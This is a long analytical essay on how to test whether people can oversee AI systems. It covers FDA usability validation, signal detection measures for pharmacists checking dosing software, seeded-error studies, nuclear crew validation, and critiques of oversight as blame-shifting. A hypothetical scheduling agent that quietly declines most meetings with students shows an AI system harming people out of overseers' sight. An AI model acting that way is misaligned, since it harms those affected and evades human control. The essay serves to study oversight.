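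ISO has since broadened its approach. A related standard on evaluation reports, ISO/IEC 25066 (2016), lists required and recommended contents for each type of evaluation and includes a sample test report. In January 2025, ISO's *Systems and software engineering* (2025) replaced the 2006 format with one that classifies approaches to evaluation and specifies what a report on each should contain. Providers can presumably use the new format to report searches for problems as well as measurements. But the contents still depend on the approach the provider selects, so a hospital can't tell whether anyone looked for dangerous errors just from a statement that a report follows the ISO format.

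### What AI adds

FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (draft guidance, January 2025) discusses the usability of AI devices in an appendix. If a device has a critical task, the draft refers the provider to the ordinary human factors method, including the validation test. The appendix mainly concerns devices that need no validation report but whose providers rely on information to control a risk.

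In such cases the provider should show that users can find the information and apply it. Users must also interpret it correctly before they can apply it. One nurse might never see the 20% figure. Another might see it but think it means that 20% of alerts are false. A third might understand it and still not know how often to check a patient who has no alert. A comprehension quiz would reveal the second nurse's mistake, but probably not the third's difficulty. For more complex devices, the draft suggests a clinical feasibility study that records how users interpreted the outputs and what they did next.

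The draft gives a reason why users are likely to misinterpret outputs. They can follow a simple decision tree and see why it recommends something. With a deep neural network, they may not understand the basis of a recommendation even if they have complete information about the model's inputs and weights, so they may not be able to check easily whether it is right. The FDA expects more difficulty when users have little training in interpreting such outputs, when they must act urgently, when the model has no evident biological mechanism behind it, and when updates keep changing the model. Many nurses on a night shift would have little such training and would have to act urgently.

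A provider's validation test must therefore include at least one scenario in which the software is wrong, as with the patient in bed 4. If the software is right about every simulated patient, nurses who just follow it will get everything right, and the test can't distinguish them from nurses who think for themselves. The FDA's general guidance supports this indirectly, since it treats rare but dangerous situations as important to test. The error must also be realistic, because almost every nurse would pass if the patient in bed 4 were visibly choking.

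Model updates are another difficulty. Fiala and Maiorana give the example of software that detects lesions in the digestive tract, whose maker changes the detection algorithm but not the interface. They consider a short statement sufficient, with no new test data, because the screen, users and instructions stay the same. That may be right for a small improvement. But users learn from experience how far to trust a system, and a model that misses fewer lesions could make doctors less watchful for the ones it still misses. Noticing a missed lesion, one of the critical tasks, would then be harder even though the screen had not changed. In the same presentation, Fiala and Maiorana acknowledge that AI and adaptive algorithms keep changing what counts as a complex interface.

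The human factors guidance concentrates on serious harm, but under the draft on AI, providers of AI devices may need to address any potential risk from misuse, including misinterpretation. This makes sense for a system that thousands of people consult every day, because small errors of interpretation can add up to considerable harm.

### How much 15 participants can reveal

The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, and possibly more for some types of device. The alert company would therefore need 45 people: 15 nurses, 15 doctors and 15 IT staff. The August 2026 revision appears to have kept this minimum. Research Collective lists changes only to the definitions, the documentation section and the report outline, and Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) reports no change to the core expectations for validation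 tests.

The number comes from a 2003 experiment by Laura Faulkner, which the FDA cites. Faulkner had 60 people with varying computer experience use a piece of software, then took 100 samples of each of several smaller sizes and checked how many of the known problems each sample had found. Samples of five people found 86% of the problems on average, but the worst found only 55%. With 15 people, the average was 97% and the minimum 90%. Doubling the sample to 30 raised the average by only two percentage points.

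These figures look reassuring, but the known problems were only those that had shown up among the 60 participants. To see what such a test could miss, suppose that each user has a probability *p* of running into a certain problem, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* participants does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which gives the following results:

| Share of users affected | 15 participants | 30 participants | 60 participants |
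|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | 96% | 99.8% |
| 5% | 54% | 79% | 95% |
| 1% | 14% | 26% | 45% |

A problem that affects one user in a hundred would probably not have appeared even among Faulkner's 60 participants, so it would not have counted as a known problem. A test with 15 people has a 14% chance of revealing it. If a design contained 20 unrelated problems of this kind, the test would reveal about three of them on average. The FDA stresses that such calculations rest on unrealistic assumptions, since users differ in how likely they are to encounter a problem. These differences matter because companies recruit volunteers, who may well be more confident or more careful than the average nurse. They would not matter much with a random sample of users, because *p* could then stand for the average likelihood.

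A test with no errors is also weaker evidence than it seems. If 15 nurses perform a task without a single error, the true error rate could still be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no errors among 15 nurses. In a hospital with 400 nurses, 18% would be about 70 people. To bring the upper limit down to 1%, the company would need 299 trials without an error. Having each of the 15 nurses assess 20 patients wouldn't be enough, because a nurse who misreads one "No alert" will probably misread the next one too.

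The three misunderstandings among 15 nurses give a similarly imprecise estimate. The observed rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 48%.

The FDA rejects this reading of the test because it regards validation as primarily qualitative. The test is meant to find which part of the interface contributed to an error and why, so that the company can improve the design. The agency explicitly does not aim to estimate how often an error occurs or to set a numerical pass mark. On this view, the company should act whether 4% or 48% of nurses misunderstand "No alert", because the interviews have shown that the label is misleading and the possible harm is death.

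This is a good reply when the test has found a problem. A few hours of testing with 15 nurses revealed a dangerous misunderstanding. The company's own analysts had predicted it and thought they had dealt with it through three risk controls, all of which would have passed a checklist.

The reply is weaker when the test finds no errors, because then there is nothing to investigate, and the claim of safe use rests on the absence of errors among very few people. A company also can't show that the benefits of the alert outweigh the residual risk without some idea of how often nurses will miss a deteriorating patient. And some failures of oversight have no single cause in the design. Nurses may understand every word on the screen and still, over hundreds of patients, check a little less often or accept a few more wrong outputs than they should. An observer wouldn't see a use error in any individual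 decision, and the pattern would show only if someone counted the results over many cases.

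## The view that the accuracy of people and AI together must be measured

Some researchers think oversight works only if people catch the system's wrong outputs and leave the right ones alone. They therefore think that to show a system can be used safely, providers must measure how often people do each over many cases and report the margin of uncertainty.

The theory behind this view comes from *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024), which argues that oversight can't be effective unless people reliably detect errors. The paper proposes analysing this with signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people make yes-or-no judgements from imperfect evidence. Signal detection theory separates sensitivity and response bias, which a simple score mixes together. Sensitivity is how well people can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and response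 bias is how readily they report an error given the same evidence.

### Hits, false alarms and workload

Take the dosing software again, with a pharmacist who approves or challenges each recommended dose. A hit is a challenge to a wrong dose, and a false alarm is a challenge to a right one. The hit rate *H* is the share of wrong doses that the pharmacist challenges, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of right doses. Sensitivity (*d′*) and response bias (*c*, for criterion) follow from the two rates:

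*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.975) is 1.96. If *d′* is 0, the pharmacist challenges right and wrong doses equally often and so isn't telling them apart. A positive *c* means that the pharmacist wants fairly strong evidence before challenging a dose, and a negative *c* means that weak evidence is enough.

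If the pharmacist challenges 70% of wrong doses and 10% of right ones, *d′* is about 1.81 and *c* about 0.38. If 20 of every 1,000 doses are wrong, the pharmacist catches 14 and misses 6, but also challenges 98 correct doses, so only one challenge in eight is justified. If each challenge means a ten-minute call to a doctor, the calls take almost 19 hours per 1,000 doses, and more than 16 of those hours are for correct doses.

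False alarms can also hurt patients. Suppose the pharmacist corrects all 14 errors, but more than one in seven of the 98 needless challenges ends with a wrong dose in place of a right one. The challenges then introduce more errors than they remove.

After weeks of calls in which the doctor confirms the dose, many pharmacists would presumably start to challenge doses less often. The table compares three pharmacists who are equally good at telling wrong doses from right ones (*d′* is 1.81 for each) but differ in how readily they challenge a dose.

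| Pharmacist | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Wrong doses caught (of 20) | Right doses challenged (of 980) | Share of challenges that are justified | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | 40% | 2% | 8 | 20 | 29% | 1.15 |
| Moderate | 70% | 10% | 14 | 98 | 13% | 0.38 |
| Suspicious | 90% | 30% | 18 | 294 | 6% | −0.38 |

A provider who tells users to be more vigilant may only make reluctant pharmacists quicker to question a dose, which would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. To catch more errors without the extra false alarms, the provider has to raise *d′*, the pharmacists' ability to tell wrong doses from right ones, for example by showing the patient's weight and kidney function beside the dose.

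Overall accuracy is a poor measure here, because someone who approves every dose unread is right 98% of the time, while the moderate pharmacist is right on about 90% of doses.

Which of the three pharmacists is best depends on what the mistakes cost. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives the standard formula for the best threshold. The overseer should challenge an output when the evidence is at least *β* times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one, where

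*β* = (share of right outputs ÷ share of wrong outputs) × (stakes for a right output ÷ stakes for a wrong output)

The stakes are the benefit of a correct decision plus the loss from an incorrect one. With 2% of doses wrong, the first factor, the ratio of right doses to wrong ones, is 49. Under the usual assumptions of the theory, the reluctant pharmacist's threshold is best if about 6 times as much is at stake in a wrong dose as in a right one. The moderate pharmacist's threshold is best if the ratio is about 25, and the suspicious pharmacist's if it is about 97. A ratio of 97 doesn't seem excessive for a drug that can kill in an overdose, provided the hospital has enough staff to handle the calls.

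### Why a provider has to report both rates

A test that counts only the errors caught can give a useless overseer a perfect score. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had five language models check an AI assistant's restaurant recommendations against a user's criteria. The evidence needed to spot each planted error was always visible, but the study varied how detailed an account the assistant gave of its own checking. The models caught 99.3% of errors when there was no account and 100% when it was most detailed, but one model's rate of rejecting correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96%. These overseers were AI models, and the two most advanced ones hardly changed, so the figures don't apply to people. But a person who rejected every recommendation would also catch every error and get a perfect score on such a test.

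An interface can also change people's threshold, the amount of evidence they need before saying yes, without changing their accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people word puzzles and asked whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some had no AI help, some saw recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time, and some got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Overall accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present than people without AI did. The threshold of those who only explored the evidence did not differ significantly from that of people without AI. Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their thresholds were no different.

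A provider who compared these designs on accuracy alone would have called them equivalent. In a criminal investigation, Benk and Miller's opening example, a lower threshold means more false accusations. The evidence is modest, since each person did only ten puzzles in the test phase and nobody was judging cases professionally. The study also counted a hit whenever someone correctly found a theme, whether or not the AI was right, so it measures how recommendations affect judgement in general rather than how well people catch AI errors.

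### Person alone, AI alone and both together

Rates of hits and false alarms describe the overseer's performance. To find out whether having an overseer helps, a provider can compare the accuracy of the person alone, the AI alone, and both together on the same cases. For human oversight, the most important comparison is between the AI alone and the two together. Suppose pharmacists working alone choose the right dose in 94% of cases, the software alone does so in 98%, and pharmacists with the software do so in 97%. The provider can truthfully advertise that the software makes pharmacists more accurate, but adding pharmacists to the software lowers accuracy from 98% to 97%. The pharmacists have therefore failed as a safeguard, unless the errors they catch are much more serious than the ones they add.

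In medical imaging, researchers usually make such comparisons in a multi-reader study. Several radiologists read the same scans with and without the AI, typically in varied order and a few weeks apart so that they forget the scans. A biopsy or later diagnosis establishes which scans showed disease. Because every reader sees every scan, the analysis can account for differences between readers and between scans, both of which matter. For example, a study with three readers and 1,000 scans can measure those three radiologists' accuracy very precisely but still give only weak evidence of how other radiologists would perform.

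The FDA's draft guidance on AI devices covers performance validation and usability in separate appendices. A reader study belongs partly to both, since it measures what users conclude from the output as well as whether the output was right. It usually won't show why a mistake happened unless the readers are also interviewed, as in a usability validation test.

Other studies measure reliance directly. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) examined cases in which a person's initial decision disagreed with the AI's recommendation, and calculated how often people accepted the advice when it was correct and when it was wrong. People rely on the AI appropriately if the first rate is high and the second is low. Where a dataset had no initial decisions, the researchers compared people who saw advice with a control group who did not, and divided the actual change by the largest possible change. For example, if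 70% of the control group get a set of cases right, and 85% do when they see correct advice, the gain is 15 percentage points out of a possible 30, so the acceptance rate for correct advice is 50%.

In that study, a "hit" means accepting correct advice, whereas for the pharmacist it means rejecting a wrong dose, so anyone comparing published hit rates has to check what each one counts. Requiring an initial decision also has a drawback for testing oversight, because a pharmacist who must write down a dose before seeing the recommendation has already done most of the checking, and many would skip that step at work.

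### Planting errors

In a seeded-error study, the tester plants wrong outputs among right ones and so knows the correct answer to every case. *Looks Fine to Me* gave each of 36 programmers six tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed visibly in two, and contained a defect that passed the automatic checks in two. The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with a result, or 39%. If the tasks were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 28% to 52%.

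The programmers' confidence ratings could not replace counting how often they missed the defect. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5.

The success rate also depended heavily on the defect, ranging from 8% for one task to 75% for another. A provider could therefore get a good result by planting errors that are easy to see. The fairest errors to plant are probably the model's own mistakes on stored data, in roughly the proportions in which it makes them. Rare but deadly errors need a separate figure, because a good average could hide the fact that nobody notices a tenfold overdose in a newborn.

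### Whole crews in a simulator

In some settings, such as nuclear control rooms, a team oversees the system and its early actions affect the situations it faces later. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews whether plant operators have tested the crew, software and hardware as one system. *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model (NUREG-0711) Revision 3* (O'Hara, Higgins and Fleger, 2012) describes this "integrated system validation" as performance-based tests of whether the whole system meets its requirements and acceptably supports safe operation.

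An earlier edition, the NRC's *NUREG-0711, Rev. 2* (2004), describes such a test. The simulator must closely reproduce the control room, including its noise and the delays before data reach the crew. Participants should be licensed operators from outside the design organisation, working in both normal and minimum crews, and the tester should avoid picking crews known to be good. The crews train until their performance is stable, but not on the test scenarios. Revision 3 simplified the guidance on scenarios and measurement, and O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues (2026) still refer to that revision in their guidelines for NRC staff.

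The 2004 edition separates measures that decide whether the design passes from measures that help to explain the result, such as workload and awareness of the situation. If a crew fails on a pass-or-fail measure, the company must resolve the problem before it can call the design validated. This differs from the FDA's approach to validation tests, which sets no numerical pass mark. The NRC also expects the company to say where each criterion comes from, and names four possible bases. Applied to medical AI, they could look like this:

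- A requirement: nurses must stop a faulty insulin pump within ten minutes, because patients come to harm after that.
- A benchmark: pharmacists must catch at least as many wrong doses with the new software as with the old.
- A norm: the hit rate must be at least typical of similar systems that others have tested.
- Expert judgement: a panel of pharmacists and doctors agrees on the lowest acceptable hit rate.

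A benchmark is often the most practical of these for AI, because the provider can measure the old way of working in the same test. Norms will be hard to use until many more providers publish comparable rates.

The provider should set its criteria before the test, as Article 9 of the AI Act already requires for metrics and thresholds, and the criteria should account for uncertainty. For the dosing software, the provider could require the 95% confidence interval for hits to be entirely above 50%, and the interval for false alarms to be entirely below 15%. The 2004 guidance calls for a further margin because performance may vary somewhat more in a real plant than in the test.

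### When errors are rare

It is hard to measure how well people oversee a good AI system because it rarely makes errors. Suppose 15 pharmacists judge 40 doses each, and 2% of the doses are wrong. Together they see about 12 wrong doses, and six or seven pharmacists see none. If they catch 8 of the 12, the hit rate is 67%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 90%. The software would fail the criterion above even if the true rate were well over 50%.

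At that error rate, the provider would need 6,000 judgements to include 120 wrong doses. At three minutes each, that is 300 hours of pharmacists' time. If the provider plants errors so that 20% of doses are wrong, 600 judgements and 30 hours are enough. If the pharmacists caught 84 of the 120, their hit rate would be 70%, with an interval from about 61% to 78%. A correct interval would be somewhat wider, because results from the same pharmacist are not independent.

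Analysts also need a correction when they calculate *d′* for one person. A pharmacist who catches all eight planted errors has a hit rate of 100%, for which *z* is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends adding a half to the number of hits and one to the number of planted errors, which gives 8.5 out of 9, or 94%. With so few errors per person, the correction noticeably affects the result.

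More seriously, people search differently when errors are common. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy, knowing what share was cancerous. When that share was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. As the share rose, they missed fewer and raised more false alarms.

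A field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform found that feedback can have the same effect. Cancerous cells always made up 20% of the images that the platform wanted labelled. Mixed in among these were images with feedback, of which either 20% or 50% showed cancerous cells. People who saw more cancerous cells in the feedback images missed fewer in the other images too, but wrongly flagged more healthy cells. None of these people were overseeing an AI system, so the effect could differ in size for pharmacists. But a test in which 20% of doses are wrong probably overstates the share of wrong doses that the same people would catch when only 2% are wrong.

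Adding more overseers doesn't necessarily help. When 10% of cells were cancerous, a majority vote of seven students missed more of the cancerous cells than a typical student did, because most students made the same mistake. Letting a single overseer's challenge stop a dose would catch more errors, but it would also cause many more false alarms.

Signal detection theory offers a partial solution. If the rarity of errors changes only people's threshold for flagging one, a test with many planted errors still gives a fair estimate of *d′*, though not of the hit rate at work. In the pharmacists table, a group that behaves like the suspicious pharmacist in the test and like the reluctant one at work would go from catching 90% of errors to catching 40%, with no change in *d′*. This assumes that *d′* stays the same at work, and boredom could well lower it. A provider should at least report what share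 of the test outputs was wrong, and test one group of participants with a more realistic share.

Where the planted errors fall in the sequence may matter too. In *Looks Fine to Me*, programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The samples are small, but the results suggest that an error puts people on guard only briefly. A tester who plants errors close together may be measuring that brief alertness.

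A provider could also ask overseers how likely an output is to be wrong, instead of asking for a yes or no. In the field experiment, Epping and colleagues averaged nine people's probabilities for each image and corrected the averages using images with known answers. When 20% of the cells in the feedback were cancerous, the corrected averages missed about 9% of cancerous cells, compared with 28% for a yes-or-no vote by nine people. The false-alarm rate was only about 3%. Few hospitals could have nine people check each dose, but a provider could use the same kind of correction to find out whether its overseers have good information but use a bad threshold for calling an output wrong.

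### Cost, disputed answers and missing thresholds

The most obvious objection is cost. Assembling hundreds of realistic cases and establishing the right answer to each costs more than the 30 hours of pharmacists' time. A provider can limit the cost by measuring only the decisions where a missed error could do serious harm. The NRC's interim staff guidance follows a similar principle, concentrating human factors reviews on the aspects of a plant that matter most for safety and are likely to make operators' work difficult. The provider can also reuse the test cases with new participants. The expense seems reasonable for software that hundreds of hospitals will use to choose drug doses, but it may not be for a small company whose tool ranks applicants for summer jobs.

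Accuracy is hard to measure in hiring and credit because nobody may know which outputs were wrong. A bank learns whether the people it lent to repaid, but not whether the people it rejected would have. Fairness is even harder to measure because, as Langer and colleagues point out in their paper on compliance testing, it has several definitions that cannot all be satisfied at once. An output can therefore be an error by one definition and correct by another.

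Langer, Baum and Schlicker reply that signal detection also works for unfairness, but that the tester must first choose a standard of what counts as unfair. *Detecting Gender Discrimination* (2026) applies signal detection theory to data on people's judgements about whether discrimination has occurred. A provider of hiring software could create pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's gender, plant cases in which the software scores the two differently, and count how many of these cases recruiters notice. The result would be evidence only of how well recruiters notice this kind of unfairness, not of whether they notice when the software undervalues career breaks, which may disadvantage far more women.

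Even where the right answers are clear, there is no agreed accuracy rate at which oversight becomes good enough. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on how people take part in running AI systems, notes that there is "no ground truth" for what is safe enough. The nuclear industry has the same problem despite its long experience. A collection of specialists' papers from the Nuclear Energy Agency (OECD-NEA, 2021) raises the question of what methods could produce acceptance criteria that justify "reasonable confidence" in a validation.

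Checklists have the same problem, but measurement at least makes the disagreement specific. A hospital that knows its pharmacists will probably miss 6 wrong doses in 1,000 and make 98 needless calls can compare those figures with its present system's and work out how many pharmacists it needs. An authority that must approve or reject the software for every hospital has a harder task, because missing 6 wrong doses in 1,000 could be better than one hospital's present system and worse than another's.

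## The view that no user test can show a system is safe to run

Suppose a provider does everything that supporters of measurement ask for and finds, with a narrow margin of uncertainty, that pharmacists caught 70% of the wrong doses in realistic cases. Sceptics would still doubt that the software is safe to run, because the result describes particular pharmacists in a particular week. After the sale, the hospital will decide how many doses each pharmacist checks and what else they have to do. Sceptics disagree about what follows from this, but few think user tests are worthless.

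### Overseers who cannot do the job

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. Green concludes that people often can't provide the oversight these policies require. They accept wrong advice, reject right advice and are bad at judging how accurate a prediction is. The policies may then cause harm themselves, because an agency can justify a flawed algorithm by saying that someone checks its output. If the algorithm hurts someone, the agency and the vendor can both blame the person who was overseeing it.

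Workload is part of the problem. In Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green says that overseers work to a tight schedule and have many cases to review. A provider can do little about a hospital's or an agency's schedule, and Green doubts that better training or design would fully solve the problem. *Automation bias in the AI Act* similarly criticizes the law for focusing on providers in a way that does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

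Green nevertheless asks for more evidence from users. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show empirically that the proposed oversight works. It would run laboratory experiments with laypeople and then with practitioners, and keep monitoring after adoption. The public would have to review and approve the agency's case before the agency could use the algorithm. The oversight would be presumed ineffective until the agency proved otherwise.

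This presumption could change whether an algorithm is used. Suppose a city's algorithm would wrongly flag 300 families a year for a fraud investigation, and the city expects its caseworkers to clear 240 of them. Without evidence that caseworkers can do this, the city would have to justify 300 wrongful investigations a year instead of 60. If it couldn't, it would need a better algorithm or evidence that its caseworkers can catch the errors. Green would still let an algorithm largely make decisions that need little discretion, provided the algorithm is trustworthy.

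Public approval would also help settle who decides how many errors are acceptable, which measurement leaves open. But it suits a city better than a private hospital or bank, neither of which answers to voters. A majority might also accept errors that fall mainly on a minority.

### Overseers who take the blame

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, examines who gets blamed after an accident. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the operator of an automated system takes the blame for a failure despite having had little control over the system, which protects the technology's reputation.

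One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room did not show the water level directly, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. The presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant and recommended more attention to human factors. But it also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures", and newspapers mostly blamed the operators.

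Elish's point about certification matters most for providers. Under the American standard that Elish cites, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing 228 people. Elish attributes the crash mainly to the interaction between the pilots and the automation, which no certificate covered. The autopilot had met the standard, so by that standard only the pilots could have failed.

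An AI provider could create the same situation with a use-related risk analysis. If the analysis lists "pharmacist checks the dose" as the risk control for a wrong recommendation, every wrong dose that reaches a patient counts on paper as the pharmacist's error. A good test result could make things worse for the pharmacist, because the hospital's lawyers could point out that most pharmacists in the test caught such errors.

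A few well-known accidents can show that misplaced blame occurs, but not how common it is. Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, which delivered massive overdoses in six known accidents. Its display indicated that it had not delivered a dose when it had. By the time the press reported the accidents, months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the technicians escaped blame. Elish also accepts that automation has made flying significantly safer overall. A system can therefore be safe for everyone else even when its operators are blamed unfairly. But unfair blame can eventually make the system less safe, because a bad display stays in use if the investigation ends with blaming the operator.

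Elish asks how certification could account for how people and machines interact. The nuclear industry's tests of whole crews are a reasonable answer, so Elish's question is an objection to certifying software alone more than to testing people. Elish also contrasts other carmakers with Google, which gave up on cars that hand control to the driver in the hardest situations because it could not reasonably solve the handoff problem. If a provider designs a system so that nobody has to take over at the last minute, it doesn't have to prove that people can.

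Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that companies have an incentive to name an overseer even if that person changes nothing. Their term, modelled on "greenwashing", means describing a system as having a "human in the loop" mainly to make it look good. The incentive is partly legal, because some rights under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing. A bank might therefore try to avoid triggering those rights by having an employee click "confirm" on every loan refusal, although the UK's data protection regulator insists that human input be meaningful.

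Wilson and colleagues reject the unsupported claim that a human makes the system safe. They recommend asking what effect the human has and whether anyone has produced evidence of it. A provider with published hit and false-alarm rates could at least partly answer that. They plan to survey practitioners on how often they override AI systems, and to observe them at work. The observations would probably be more informative, since people may misremember their overrides.

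### Institutions that expect overseers to err

If overseers are unreliable, an organisation can plan for their failures. Political theorists call this institutionalised distrust. Democracies limit terms of office and let courts overturn decisions because officials may be incompetent or have bad incentives. These precautions give citizens better grounds to trust officials.

A hospital could treat its pharmacists similarly. They would record their reasons for approving the riskiest doses, decide the most dangerous cases in pairs, and oversee the software for a fixed period before someone reassessed them. A separate team with no stake in the result would audit a sample of approved doses. The hospital would also need evidence that the second check catches what the first misses, which a test of individual pharmacists can't provide.

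That evidence is harder to get than it may seem. If two pharmacists each miss 30% of wrong doses and their mistakes are unrelated, only 9% of wrong doses get past both. If they miss the same doses, the figure stays at 30%. Most students in the white-blood-cell experiments made the same mistakes, which suggests that shared mistakes are a serious possibility.

Audits need large samples too. Of every 1,000 doses, the moderate pharmacist in the earlier example approves 888, including 6 that are wrong. An auditor who rechecked 500 of those approvals would expect to find about three errors, which is enough to show that errors get through but too few to tell a good pharmacist from a mediocre one.

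### Skill that fades after the test

Even a perfect test may go out of date, because using the system changes the people who oversee it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) points out that overseers keep their competence through practice, and that the AI now does the work they would have practised on. Elish gives a possible example from Flight 447. Two of its three pilots had substantial flying experience only in highly automated Airbuses, and lost skill may have contributed to their failure to correct the stall. Pharmacists who take part in a test this year probably learned to work out doses without AI, but some who start in ten years may never have regularly worked them out themselves.

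A hospital could give its pharmacists regular practice without the software and test them again every year. But the provider has to make its case before the sale, when those results don't exist yet.

Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, draws a more radical conclusion. The ability to oversee a system is invisible in its output and declines precisely when the system is good, and records of assigned staff and training are a poor substitute for it. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, argues that a provider can certify this ability only by promising to pay if things go wrong. The promise has to be large, because clients can't prove every failure. If a failure costs the client *v* and the client can prove it with probability *θ*, the promised payment *L* must satisfy

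*L* ≥ *v* ÷ *θ*

to cover the client's loss on average. For a loss of €100,000 that the client can prove half the time, the provider must promise at least €200,000. It must also have the money, and a court must be willing to enforce a payment of twice the actual loss. Where courts enforce only compensation, the promise falls short whenever some failures are impossible to prove.

A company that stakes its own money presumably believes its system and overseers are good, but it could be wrong, especially about rare failures it has never seen. Bauer's argument is also a theoretical model, with parameters that Bauer calibrated instead of estimating from data. A payment compensates a patient's family only after the patient has been harmed, so for a dosing system it can supplement evidence of safety but hardly replace it.

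### Systems that act too fast or too often

Some systems leave no time for anyone to intervene. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian. According to The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, the car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes and alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision. The article uses the crash to argue for compulsory oversight tests, but no test is needed to show that 0.2 seconds is too short to stop a car. A better design would have helped more than a test. Elish reports that Uber's software had disabled the car's factory-fitted safety features, which would probably have braked in time.

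AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, are hard to oversee even when no step is urgent. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that answers a research leader's messages and schedules meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. If it handles 40 and the leader spends a minute checking each, checking takes 40 minutes of every hour and there is little point in having the agent. Looking only at totals is quicker but can miss individual mistakes. Checking decisions one at a time can also miss a pattern, because each meeting the agent declines may be easy to justify even if, over a week, most of the refusals go to students who need supervision.

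Baum and colleagues therefore want people to do much of their overseeing before the agent acts. The person responsible writes what they call a normative agenda, lets the agent work within it, inspects the logs afterwards and revises the agenda. For an agent that handles job applications, the four kinds of content in an agenda could look like this:

- Purposes: find qualified candidates for a post within six weeks.
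- Limits: the agent may invite applicants to an interview but may not reject anyone.
- Considerations: a career break is not a sign of low ability.
- Triggers for handing over to a person: an applicant asks for a disability adjustment, or the invitation rates for men and women differ by more than ten percentage points.

This kind of oversight complements real-time intervention, because the triggers bring a person back in during the work. Baum and colleagues consider it compatible with Article 14 of the AI Act. In their reading, Article 26 could require the deployer to write the agenda, while the provider would have to build an agent that can follow it.

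The proposal is philosophical, and Baum and colleagues offer no experiment to show that it works. They acknowledge that agendas and inspection records could become "oversight theatre", with all the right documents but no real control. They also think current agents probably don't meet their three conditions: that people can express the agenda as reasons, check the agent's conduct against it, and change it effectively. If a high-risk agent needs such oversight but can't meet these conditions, they say organisations should postpone using it.

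This approach would still use user tests, but for different tasks. A provider could ask 15 recruiters to write an agenda, run the agent on simulated applications, and check whether it did anything the recruiters would have forbidden had they thought of it. The provider could also plant a pattern of unfair decisions in a week's logs and count how many recruiters found it. Baum and colleagues' own research questions include how people write agendas and when inspectors lose vigilance.

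### Systems more accurate than their overseers

Another argument against relying on overseers is that the system may be better at the task than they are. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, was right in 83% of very hard published cases, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference material. On emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. If physicians are so much less accurate than the system on these cases, letting them override it could add more errors than it removes.

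The physician's task would be demanding. In 1,000 cases like the very hard ones, the system gets 830 right and 170 wrong. Suppose a physician rejects 85 of the wrong diagnoses, or half, and finds the right one in 36% of those cases, which corrects about 31. If the physician also replaces 10% of the right diagnoses with wrong ones, 83 patients lose a correct diagnosis, and accuracy falls from 83% to about 78%. With 31 corrections, the physician does more good than harm only if they replace fewer than 3.7% of the right diagnoses. This calculation assumes that physicians do as well on the cases the system gets wrong as on the rest, which could be too optimistic or too pessimistic.

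Studies of people working with AI also provide some evidence. Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred such studies, which found that people and AI together did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together reduced accuracy where the AI outperformed people and improved it where the AI did not.

The Microsoft result doesn't settle what would happen in a hospital. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study was a simulation and did not establish outcomes for patients. The physicians were generalists, and the technology site TechCrunch objected that specialists or teams handle such cases in practice, according to the South Korean news report *"Better than a doctor"* (Park, 2026). The figures also compare the system alone with physicians alone, so they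 don't measure how accurate a physician is when checking the system's work.

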